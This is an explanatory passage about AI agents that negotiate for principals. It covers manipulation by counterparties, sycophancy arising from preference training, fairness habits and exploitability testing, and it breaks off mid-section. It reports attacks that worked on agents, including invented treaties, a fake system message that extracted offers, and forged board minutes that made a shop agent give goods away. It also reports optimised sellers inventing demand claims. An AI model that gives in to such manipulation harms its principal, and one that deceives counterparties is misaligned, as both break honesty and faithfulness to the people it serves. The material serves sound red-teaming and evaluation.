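Developers train language models to help with almost any request, including playing a character or connecting two unrelated subjects. When a counterparty invents a treaty on coffee prices, a model trained this way may look for a sensible reply within the story instead of rejecting it. The delegate's role also comes from text in its prompt, so a long enough conversation about a different role can compete with that text.

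In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) show that training can easily change whether a model refuses. They trained Qwen3-8B further on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant persuades somebody, with almost no examples of declining a request. In a game where the model held $100 and another agent asked for money, it gave away 12 percent of the money before this training and 84 percent after it. Training a sales agent this way could make it worse at protecting its own money. The comparison covers one model and one set of dialogues, and the two versions ran on different systems. Training can also make a model more resistant to begging and insults.

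### How well familiar appeals work

In the full experiment, 15 agents played 1,049 of these games, each taking both roles against every other agent. The holder could donate if it judged that reasonable, but was instructed to keep as much as possible. The asker could use emotion, urgency and argument, but not threats or deception.

The amount transferred depended far more on which agent held the money than on which one asked for it. The holder's identity accounted for 47 percent of the variance, and the asker's for 2 percent. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 percent. Changing the plea also made little difference. Askers raised 19.8 percent of the money when they spoke for one person in need and 22.0 percent when they spoke for a group in a crisis, a gap chance could easily explain. Other changes to the wording might matter more.

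Holders usually gave nothing or a lot, keeping everything in 47 percent of games and losing everything in 11 percent. If the first concession was $5 or less, the holder went on to give away the full $100 in 4 percent of games, compared with 80 percent if it was between $25 and $50. A generous model will make both large first concessions and later ones, so this doesn't prove that the first causes the others. Still, a principal has reason to step in as soon as a delegate makes a large concession in response to a plea. Skill at asking did not predict resistance. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the stronger askers but gave away 30 percent as a holder.

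Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested false deadlines and invented legal or policy limits on 17 models negotiating disputes over things like refunds and deposits. Each dispute had several versions that differed only in the counterparty's wording. Compared with a cooperative counterparty, false deadlines raised the share of negotiations in which the model broke a duty to its principal by 1 percentage point, and invented limits didn't raise it. Neither effect was statistically significant, whereas prompt injection raised the share by 16 points. However, a poor price within the principal's limit didn't count as a breach, so these figures don't measure whether false deadlines hurried models into worse deals within that limit.

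Optimisation can produce such appeals without anyone writing them by hand. In *EvoEmo* (2025), sellers optimised for their own payoff came to threaten price rises after a few rounds and to make false claims about demand.

### Thirty thousand whimsical strategies

In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a Microsoft Research study from May 2026, Huang, Payne and colleagues looked for appeals that human testers would be unlikely to invent. Asking a language model for manipulative tactics had produced the usual ones, such as anchoring and appeals to authority. So they gave it 2,500 Wikipedia articles as starting points and generated about 12 strategies from each, about 30,000 in total.

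The article on activation functions, a component of neural networks, led to a buyer that said its wallet's algorithm was mathematically unable to pay more than $3 per coffee bean. An article on Aboriginal Australians mentioned rising seas, and the resulting buyer offered to rescue a seller "stranded on Zero Cash Island". Another buyer cited a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that capped the price at $2.

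Each strategy became instructions for a buyer run by GPT-5. The seller had ten beans and valued each at $4. The buyer valued each at $8 and had $30 to spend. They had five turns to make offers, accept or walk away. Huang and colleagues counted a loss when an agent took a deal worse than walking away, which for the seller meant a price below $4 per bean. Selling all ten beans for the buyer's $30, for example, would leave the seller $10 worse off than keeping them.

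GPT-5 made no losses in 1,000 negotiations with itself when neither side had a strategy. Against buyers with whimsical strategies, Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2 percent of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5 percent and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1 percent. In some cases Qwen3-4B lost nearly everything it had.

The strategies probably did cause GPT-5's losses. If its normal loss rate were also 0.5 percent, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 1,000 negotiations without a loss. Huang and colleagues don't report normal loss rates for the other two sellers, so the 17.1 percent is hard to interpret. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, another small Qwen model sold below cost about as often to buyers whose budgets didn't cover the cost, even though those buyers told no strange stories, so Qwen3-4B may simply be bad at walking away from a deal.

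Huang and colleagues suggest that the strategies work because safety training covers mainly tactics that work on people. Models learn from human writing, human ratings and attacks that human testers think of, so a tactic that would fool few people rarely appears in training. The researchers say the sellers handled familiar tactics well, often by naming the tactic in their reasoning or making a counteroffer. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because they give no loss rates for familiar tactics in the same game. They also didn't try the strategies on people, so we don't know that a human seller would dismiss them. In several of their examples the buyer demands a price below $4 per bean, and simply repeating "$3" might have caused some of the same losses.

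Many of these stories wouldn't justify the sale even if they were true. If the buyer really can't pay more than $3 from its wallet, a seller who values a bean at $4 should keep it. A seller who agrees to the sale has stopped comparing the price with its outside option. A program that blocks any sale below $4 would prevent this mistake without having to judge the story. Claims about the goods are harder to deal with. Another buyer in the study warned that a climate crisis would make the beans worthless. A seller who believed this would value the beans less and lower its limit, unless it changed the limit only for facts it had checked.

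The test also leaves out most of the harm a story could do. A seller talked down from $6 to $4.10 gives up 95 percent of its surplus on each bean, but this doesn't count as a loss. Only sellers faced the strategies, and GPT-5 was the only buyer. The loss rates are averages over all the strategies, whereas a real counterparty could keep reusing the few that worked.

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tested newer models against both hand-written and whimsical manipulation, but doesn't separate their results. When scheduling meetings, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely refused to deal with a manipulative counterparty and ended up with much worse times for their users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more often. When buying products, the models refused more often than in scheduling, and those that went ahead did about as badly as they did against ordinary sellers, because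 they already gave ordinary sellers nearly all the surplus. Telling the models to push for the best outcome for their users raised GPT-5.4's share of the available value by 12 percentage points in purchases, but barely helped GPT-4.1.

### Customers who talked an AI shopkeeper into giving things away

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from the firm Andon Labs. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack.

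Employees talked Claudius into handing out numerous discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the 25 percent staff discount, since nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that training the model as a helpful assistant made it too quick to grant requests.

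The shop lost money for other reasons too. Claudius priced metal cubes below cost because it hadn't researched the price, and it passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. The shop's total loss is therefore a poor measure of how much it lost by giving in to pleading.

Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal ran a similar machine in her newsroom for three weeks in late 2025, and To Vima republished her account. The first version, also on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few colleagues could talk to it, but became easier to sway when nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. After more than 140 messages, a reporter persuaded it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. When a colleague then cited a made-up company rule and told it to stop charging, it cut all prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing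 purposes" and gave it away. The business lost more than $1,000.

Both groups of customers were trying to break the system, and they had far more time than most people spend haggling. They also worked for the organisation that hosted the machine, so an appeal to an office rule was more plausible coming from them than from an outside supplier. Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius might have lost track of its goals as the conversation history filled its context. A principal can reduce this risk by having the delegate end talks after a set number of messages without a new offer.

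### What improved when Anthropic revised the shop

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave it better research tools, a record of customers and a constant view of what each item had cost. Claudius also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Prices rose, waits got longer, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes.

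It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many weaknesses. The company made the changes gradually and many overlapped, so their separate effects are unclear. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts, which made the shop easier to run.

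New invented stories still worked. One employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. In the newsroom, the revised version refused discounts for a while. Then the reporter who had invented the Soviet history forged board minutes suspending Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed them on, Seymour eventually accepted them, and everything was free again.

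A supervising agent is a weak check if the same document can fool both it and the agent it supervises. The forged minutes also included a supposed change to the principal's instructions, which no counterparty has the right to change. A delegate should accept such changes only through a channel that the other side can't write to.

### When the principal wants to be kind

Some principals don't want their delegate to take every dollar it can. One participant in Project Deal told Anthropic's interviewer that he wanted to help his colleagues explore hobbies and make things. Compromise can also serve the principal's own interests. In an example from Microsoft Research, pushing too hard when scheduling a meeting with a senior executive could damage a valuable relationship. Selling to a colleague at a low price can therefore be a success, even if it scores poorly on a benchmark that measures only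 money.

Yielding to pleas is a poor way to be kind, because anyone can plead. Suppose a buyer thinks paying an extra 10 is worth 15 if the seller is in real hardship, and worth nothing otherwise. The extra payment is worthwhile only if the hardship is more than two-thirds likely to be real. If all sellers claim hardship but only one in five is telling the truth, the buyer pays 10 for an expected benefit of 3. A delegate known for giving in will also attract more pleas.

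The principal can instead decide in advance whom to favour and by how much. For an item worth 80, with a benchmark price of 60, the instructions might read:

> Pay private sellers up to 65 without pressing for less, whether or not they mention hardship. Bargain normally with companies. If someone asks for more because of hardship, send me the request and any evidence. Never pay more than 80.

This costs the principal at most 5 per deal compared with the benchmark, unless the principal approves more, and sellers gain nothing by inventing a sad story. It also fits the form of mandate Liu tested, which has one range the delegate may accept alone, another where it must ask, and a hard limit.

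Specific figures are safer here than a general instruction to be reasonable. In the experiment by Sadab and colleagues, all holders had the same instructions to keep as much as possible but donate if they judged it reasonable. Depending on the model, they refused the first request in 27 to 100 percent of games.

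## Checking for trained agreeableness and fairness habits

A delegate can concede too much even when the other side neither pleads nor lies. Developers train most language models to give answers that people like, and people often like agreement, so the models tend to agree. Many models also favour equal splits in economic games. A counterparty can exploit the tendency to agree by being pleasant, and the preference for equal splits by misstating what an equal split would be.

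### How preference training can produce sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's trained tendency to agree with or please the party it is talking to. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how it can grow during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of training on human preferences. In RLHF, a separate reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers how to score them. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

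Suppose every reply to a mistaken user either agrees or corrects the mistake, and agreeing replies score higher by a fixed amount. Ideal training makes each reply more or less likely in proportion to exp(reward / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The odds of agreement therefore become

new odds = old odds × exp(reward advantage / β)

If the original model agrees 20 percent of the time, its odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. With a reward advantage of 0.5 and a β of 0.25, training multiplies these odds by e², about 7.4. The new odds are 1.85, so the model now agrees about 65 percent of the time. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this penalty, so 0.25 here is 4 in their notation.)

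The raters' bias can be quite small. In the standard model of pairwise comparisons, an advantage of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing answer 62 percent of the time. With a stronger penalty (a β of 1), agreement would rise only to 29 percent. A model that originally agreed just 1 percent of the time would reach about 7 percent with the weaker penalty. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has little effect where the original model is confident regardless of what the user believes.

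Real rewards vary from reply to reply, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average. In the experiments, reward gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration. There is also evidence that raters have the necessary bias. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering.

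Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 would bring the rate back to 20 percent. Rewarding a delegate for profit instead can make it less honest, as happened with a trained Qwen model in the haggling trials.

### From pleasing users to conceding to opponents

Preference training teaches a model to please its users, but the counterparty is not a user, and giving up money is different from agreeing with a false belief. One disposition could plausibly cause both behaviors, since the model reads the counterparty's messages in much the same way as a user's, but this is an inference. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, call sycophancy only a "candidate" explanation for agents that concede too early.

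Models give way to other AI agents in debates about facts. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites experiments in which agents abandoned correct answers under pressure from their peers, even when the stronger models were in the majority. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), telling agents that being correct would be rewarded didn't reduce the number of correct answers they gave up. But agents in a debate share a goal and may sensibly defer to each other when unsure, so *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures how conformity varies with a model's uncertainty. A delegate told that the item is worth 80 has no reason to be unsure of its limit, although it may well be unsure what price is reasonable.

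Instructing an AI agent to be agreeable clearly affects how it bargains. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), buyers with agreeable personalities had given up over 40 percent of the refund they were claiming by the end of the talks, while disagreeable buyers stayed below 10 percent for most of the talks. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) also found that GPT-4 scored lower in disputes when its assigned personality was more agreeable, but found no such link among human negotiators.

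The effect may be strongest when an agent decides whether to accept a deal. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), GPT-4o agents with disagreeable personalities moved from their opening offer in 90 percent of runs, close to the normal 95 percent, but accepted a deal in only 1 percent. An agreeable personality can therefore be an advantage when any deal is better than none. The agreeable job candidates in *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025) closed 95 percent of their negotiations, and the disagreeable ones closed none.

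All these experiments changed the prompt, so they don't show what preference training does. A negotiator's role might make a model less sycophantic. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 13 small models 275 personas and asked them to agree with users' opinions. Nine of the models agreed more often when their persona was more agreeable. But most models agreed less often with users when they had a persona than when they had none, and Llama 3.1 8B's agreement rate fell from 36 percent to an average of 5 percent. The prompts concerned ethics, politics and personal choices, so the result may not extend to prices.

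None of these experiments puts the same model through the same negotiations before and after preference training, which would be a direct test. Sadab and colleagues came closer. They found that further training made a Qwen model give away far more money, but they trained it on persuasion dialogues, without human ratings.

### How models divide gains compared with people

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had people and AI agents play the same trading game. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Over nine turns, one player at a time offered chips of one colour for chips of another. The 216 human participants received the money their trades earned. Groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5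 Pro agents then played from the same starting positions.

The third group consisted of Bayesian agents, programs built for this game. They kept a probability for each set of values the other players might have, and ruled out any set that another player's decision contradicted. For each possible trade, they multiplied the gain by the chance that somebody would accept, then proposed the trade with the highest result.

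The Bayesian agents earned the most, reaching 74 percent of the possible gains in the simplest version, although other players often rejected their offers. GPT-4o did about as well as the humans, and Gemini did worse. The humans tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while both language models often offered more, sometimes five for one. Many of the models' proposals brought them almost no gain or a loss, and the other players accepted most of these offers.

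Qian and colleagues call this a "concessionary posture", but poor arithmetic could produce some of the same offers. Two smaller models they tried couldn't make basic profitable trades. Prompting the main models to generate several proposals and choose among them didn't significantly improve their earnings. If generosity and miscalculation look the same in the results, a principal needs to test for them separately, for example by asking the delegate to state what each offer is worth before sending it.

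In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah and colleagues set a bargaining zone of $225,000 to $235,000. Human negotiators also reliably settled near the middle, at about $230,000, even when they could exchange only numbers. In those numerical negotiations, GPT-4.1-mini revealed its limit early and showed almost no resistance to conceding. It can't have been responding to a friendly tone, because it saw only numbers from the other side.

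In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum and the other has no say, so giving money away can't be a tactic to avoid refusal. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B gave away 46.4 percent on average, compared with about 28 percent for people in earlier research. Calling the model selfish in the prompt reduced this to 22.1 percent, though a purely selfish player would give nothing. A delegate told to look after only its principal might likewise keep some of its habit of giving.

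The researchers then identified patterns of activity inside the model that differed between generous and selfish choices, and strengthened or weakened them. This changed how much the model gave away and how it played the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can refuse it, leaving both with nothing. So in this model, giving to a passive recipient and bargaining with someone who can refuse appear to rely partly on the same mechanism. The experiment doesn't show whether preference training created that mechanism.

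Some evidence suggests that a model's cooperativeness does not simply carry over to bargaining. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. But in a game where both players name the share they want and get nothing if the total exceeds 100 percent, models demanded 32 to 51 percent whether or not they cooperated in other games.

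That doesn't quite rule out a link. Anthropic's models, whose larger versions were the most cooperative, demanded 32 to 41 percent, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. An opponent that knew a delegate would never demand over 41 percent could safely ask for 59. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent, while people offer about 40 percent on average. A principal can't rely on these figures for long, because an upgraded model may negotiate very differently. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent with GPT-4o-mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano.

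### How a seller exploits an equal split

With a value of 80 and a cost of 40, an equal split means a price of 60, but a delegate can work this out only if it knows the cost. Suppose the seller claims that the item cost 60. The delegate calculates

(60 + 80) / 2 = 70

and pays 70. It believes that each side gains 10, but the seller gains 30. Every extra dollar the seller adds to the claimed cost raises the price by 50 cents, so the delegate's wish to be fair rewards the lie. A seller who goes on exaggerating can take nearly the whole surplus.

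Unlike splitting the difference between two offers, this doesn't require the seller to open with an extreme price. The seller could claim a cost of 60, ask for 70, and invite the delegate to check the arithmetic. The arithmetic would be correct, and a delegate that looks only for aggressive tactics might find nothing wrong.

The buyer could lie as well. If the seller truthfully gives its cost as 40 and the buyer claims to value the item at only 60, an equal split gives a price of 50. But if both sides lie, they can miss a deal that would have benefited both. A seller who claims a cost of 65 and a buyer who claims a value of 55 will find no price that fits both claims, even though a sale would create a surplus of 40.

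A delegate can still aim for an equal split if it calculates the split from the benchmark evidence gathered before the talks rather than from the seller's figure.

Equal division can also be wasteful when the deal has several parts. In the earlier example of forest and farmland, communities A and B start with half of each. A delegate that insisted on dividing each kind of land equally would never trade, and both communities would miss the gains from a full exchange. Fairness in a value bargain has to be judged by what each party gains by its own standards, which is harder to observe than how much land it gets.

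### When warmth helps

The largest competition between AI negotiators suggests that a principal should not make its delegate cold and demanding, although the evidence so far might seem to favor doing so. Vaccaro and colleagues ran 180,098 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a rental contract and a job offer, among other scenarios. GPT-4.5 scored each entrant's prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and firmness).

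Warm agents got less from each completed deal, but they closed enough extra deals to earn more overall and create more joint value. Dominant agents reached an impasse more often, which offset some of what they gained by claiming more.

Whether a warm or a dominant delegate is better depends on what the buyer can get after an impasse. Suppose a warm delegate closes 90 percent of its negotiations and gains 18 from each deal, while a dominant one closes 60 percent and gains 24. If an impasse yields nothing, the warm delegate averages 16.2 per negotiation and the dominant one 14.4. If the buyer can go to another seller after an impasse and gain 10, the averages become 17.2 and 18.4, so the dominant delegate does better.

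MIT Sloan describes two of the competing agents. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. It struggled to claim much value because other agents often walked away. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It reached deals easily and did well in them.

A third agent claimed a lot of value by exploiting its opponents' readiness to follow instructions. It sent what looked like a system message, which asked for three offers, from an opening offer to the best and final one, and promised that the agent wouldn't see them. But it ranked in the bottom 12 percent for how satisfied its opponents were, which hurt its overall position. A seller might not care about that in a single sale, but a supplier that expects to deal with the same buyer again probably would.

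In the competition, warm prompts were associated with good results, but warmth may not have caused them. Entrants chose their own wording, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have prepared their agents better. An AI opponent trained to be pleasant may be unusually responsive to pleasantness. Each negotiation was also a single encounter. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other is rude.

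### When refusing an unfair offer helps

A preference for fairness can also protect a delegate. In the deadline example, a delegate that accepts any price below 80 on its last turn may end up paying 79. If a seller with a cost of 40 knows that the delegate refuses any price above 65, it does better to ask for 65 and earn 25 than to ask for more and earn nothing. The buyer then keeps 15 instead of 1.

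This protection can make the delegate reject good deals. A seller whose cost really is 70 might ask for 72, and the delegate would turn down a deal worth 8 to its principal. The limit also needs to be a fixed figure, because a seller could get around a rule that capped its share of the surplus at half by claiming a higher cost.

The other side has to believe in the refusal as well. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) discusses research suggesting that people care less about fairness when they deal with machines, and that a machine's refusal lacks the social meaning of a person's. But losing a profitable sale costs a seller the same amount whether a person or a machine refuses, so a published rule or a record of past refusals could still make the refusal believable. A refusal that comes from the model's simulated mood is less dependable. In *Sparks of Rationality*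 (2026), most models rejected unfair offers more often after the researchers induced sadness or disgust.

Training a delegate to be selfish could remove this protection. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, pushing the model towards generosity or selfishness affected both the offers it made and the lowest offer it would accept. A developer who removes a model's habit of offering half should therefore check whether it has also become willing to accept very little.

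### A warm manner with firm terms

*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) treats warmth and dominance as separate scales, so a delegate can be high on both. This follows the old advice to be soft on the people and hard on the problem. Human negotiators find the combination difficult to sustain, and studies of them have mixed findings on warmth. In one study the paper cites, communicating warmly led to worse financial results when haggling over a fixed amount. In another, strategic displays of positive emotion helped people close deals and win concessions.

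Experiments on AI agents often change manner and terms together. Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, assigned emotions to buyers and sellers run by five language models, in negotiations over 350 products. These are the results by the buyer's emotion:

| Buyer's emotion | Share of negotiations ending in a deal | Average discount from the retail price |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% |
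| None | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% |
| Anger | 0.4% | Almost no deals |

In half of the trials the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so no more than 50 percent should have ended in a deal. Happy buyers closed nearly twice as many deals as buyers with no assigned emotion and got slightly larger discounts, so a friendly manner may not cost the buyer money. But each emotion came with bargaining instructions, and those for angry agents were to be firm and resist discount requests. Luca and colleagues also tried assigning only the emotion and got consistent results for the share of deals, so the extra instructions probably don't explain everything. Telling a model that it is angry may still change its offers as well as its wording. The discounts are also hard to compare because they cover only completed deals, and the buyers may have bought different products.

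A principal can keep a delegate's politeness from affecting its offers by having one part of the system choose the price and another part, which cannot change that price, write the message. The delegate can then thank the seller, ask about the item and explain its position politely while its offer stays at 60.

### Testing the delegate for these habits

A model's record as an assistant is only a rough guide to how it will negotiate. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) measured sycophancy in 46.0 percent of adversarial conversations for a Gemini model and 9.6 percent for a Claude model, but those conversations tested whether the model gave in to a user, not to an opposing negotiator. The principal should therefore run the delegate against a simulated opponent, changing one thing at a time between runs.

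To test the effect of tone, the principal can write a fixed list of asks, such as 79, 75, 72 and 70, and prepare neutral, polite and hostile messages for each. The facts must be the same in every version. "I'd be delighted to work with you, and I can do 75" works, but "I can do 75 because you seem serious" hints that the seller is eager. The opponent must also make the same asks whatever the delegate replies. The simulated opponents in *TERMS-Bench* are useful for other tests, but they adjust their concessions to the delegate's behaviour, so a small early difference could change every later offer.

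Suppose the delegate's offer after the fourth ask averages 62 against the neutral opponent and 66 against the polite one. The polite wording has cost the principal 4. If individual offers have a standard deviation of 6 and the principal runs each version 100 times, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.85, so a gap of 4 is very unlikely to be chance, though a gap of 1 could easily be. The principal should also compare how often the delegate accepts the final ask, since agreeableness may affect acceptances without affecting offers.

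The same set-up can test the other habits:

| What to change | What to keep fixed | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's tone | Asks and facts | Larger concessions to a polite opponent than to a neutral one |
| The delegate's own manner | Its instructions on price, and the opponent's messages | Larger concessions when the delegate is told to be warm |
| The cost the seller claims, without proof | Asks, tone and outside evidence | Offers rise by about half of any increase in the claimed cost |
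| A final take-it-or-leave-it price | Everything said before it | The delegate accepts prices that the principal told it to refuse |
| Who says that "75 is a fair price" | The wording and the evidence | The delegate's estimate of a fair price moves towards 75 |

The last of these tests most directly checks whether sycophancy toward the user carries over to the counterparty. The principal can attribute the statement to the user in some runs and to the counterparty in others, and compare both with runs where nobody makes it. If the estimate moves only when the statement comes from the user, the model is sycophantic but may still resist an opponent. If it moves just as much when the statement comes from the counterparty, a confident seller can shift the delegate's idea of fairness without giving any evidence. The principal should repeat all five tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

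## Testing an agent against an opponent that adapts to it

An agent can do well against every scripted opponent and still lose money to a real one, because a real counterparty can search for an approach that works on that particular agent. Much of this search can happen before the negotiation starts. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the counterparty can rent the same model, give it instructions like those a buyer would write, and rehearse thousands of negotiations against it. In the real negotiation, it then uses only the approach that earned the most.

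### Why average results mislead

Suppose a seller tries 1,000 openings on a copy of a buyer's delegate. The price ends at 60 for 995 of them and at 79 for the other five, so the average is 60.1. A buyer who tests the delegate on a random sample of openings will probably conclude that it gets the benchmark price of 60, but the seller can get 79 every time by reusing one of the five openings that led to that price.

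Rehearsal can pay for itself quickly if the two sides deal often. If a practice negotiation costs 5 cents, 10,000 of them cost $500. A supplier that expects 1,000 deals with the same delegate recovers that money if rehearsal raises its average price by 50 cents.

The copy will differ from the real delegate because the counterparty doesn't know the principal's limit or private instructions. The counterparty can rehearse against several plausible versions and keep an approach that works on most of them. Records of earlier negotiations can partly replace a copy. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes an agent that was tuned against a known pool of opponents using 77,467 logged games. A counterparty can also keep adapting during the talks. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a negotiating model to list five strategies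 at every turn and choose the best one based on its past interactions with the opponent.

### Best response and exploitability

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most against an opponent's fixed strategy. Suppose someone playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to play paper every round. It wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

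This game is zero-sum, which means that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Every finite two-player game of this kind has a value, the average result that a perfect player can guarantee against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, and a player can guarantee it by choosing each move a third of the time. Exploitability measures how far an agent falls below the value when its opponent plays a best response:

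exploitability = value of the game − agent's average result against a best response

For the player who favours rock, this is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. This player breaks even against someone who picks moves at random, so testing against random opponents would not reveal the weakness.

Contests between strong players can be just as misleading. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an agent on 100,000 games of Leduc poker, a small version of poker used in research. A much stronger program beat it by 0.72 per game. An exact best response would have won 4.78, summed over both seats. The best response to an agent that chose its moves at random would have won 4.74, so the trained agent was slightly easier to exploit than the random one.

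The top three full-size poker programs in the 2016 computer poker competition finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.) Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built an opponent that looks only one action ahead and tested it against two of these programs and some older ones. It won several big blinds per hand from each program, which is more than the 0.75 a player would lose by folding every hand.

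In games this large, nobody can calculate the exact best response, and a search for one gives only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is. Lisý and Bowling's opponent plays legal poker, so on average it can't win more than a perfect best response, but it can win much less. For example, a best response to a player who calls every bet wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Their opponent won nothing, and so revealed no weakness, when it could only fold or call. It won 34 big blinds per hand when it could also raise, and 49 when it waited until the third round to raise.

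The effort an attack takes also matters. Timbers and colleagues compare a chess program that loses only to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both always lose to a best response, so they are equally exploitable, but the first is the better player. They therefore suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs to exploit an agent.

Training an attacker is often easier than training the agent it attacks, because once the agent is fixed, the attacker's problem doesn't change while it learns. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which describes an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, a small network was enough to train such attackers. They earned less against later versions of the agent, about 0.25 units per round.

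### Choosing a benchmark for a bargain

Bargaining has no single value to compare an agent's result with. It isn't zero-sum, since both sides gain from a deal and both lose if the talks fail, and it has many Nash equilibria. *Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. If the seller insists on 70 and the buyer will pay up to 70, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The same is true at 45 or 75, and the buyer's surplus differs at each price.

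The principal therefore has to choose a benchmark, and the definition becomes

exploitability = benchmark surplus − principal's average surplus against a best-responding counterparty

The buyer's delegate in the earlier example trusts the cost the seller claims and splits the surplus equally. It keeps 20 against an honest seller with a cost of 40, but only 0.5 against a seller who claims a cost of 79. If the benchmark is 20 and claimed costs are whole numbers, the delegate's exploitability is 19.5. The table compares this delegate with three others.

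| Delegate's rule | Seller's best response | Buyer keeps | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the midpoint of 80 and the claimed cost | Claim 79 | 0.5 | 19.5 |
| Accept any price below 80 | Ask for 79 | 1 | 19 |
| Accept any price up to 60 | Ask for 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Never accept | None works | 0 | 20 |

A delegate that refuses every deal never loses money but has the worst score here. It would look perfect if the benchmark were the outside option, so a tester should report results against both benchmarks. The delegate that accepts prices up to 60 looks perfect only because the seller's cost is 40. It would turn down good deals with higher-cost sellers, so the test has to cover a range of seller costs.

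*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) notes that choosing the right benchmark for a setting may require expertise in game theory. It compares equilibrium play with the Nash bargaining solution in simulated conversations, and the two roughly agreed by the end of its meeting-scheduling test.

In a bargain, the counterparty's gain can also differ from the principal's loss. Suppose a seller persuades a buyer's delegate to collect the goods, which costs the buyer 15 but saves the seller only 5. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a measure called NashConv, which adds up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. This shows how close a set of strategies is to equilibrium, but not how much a principal could lose through its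 delegate. An opponent that searches only for profit may also miss a flaw that would hurt the principal without earning the opponent anything, and a hostile rival might exploit that flaw.

### An opponent optimised for profit

Wang, Politi and colleagues carried out this kind of search on language models in *Profit is the Red Team* (March 2026). Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The researchers kept each of six target models fixed and used GPT-5.2 as the attacker in four games of up to ten turns.

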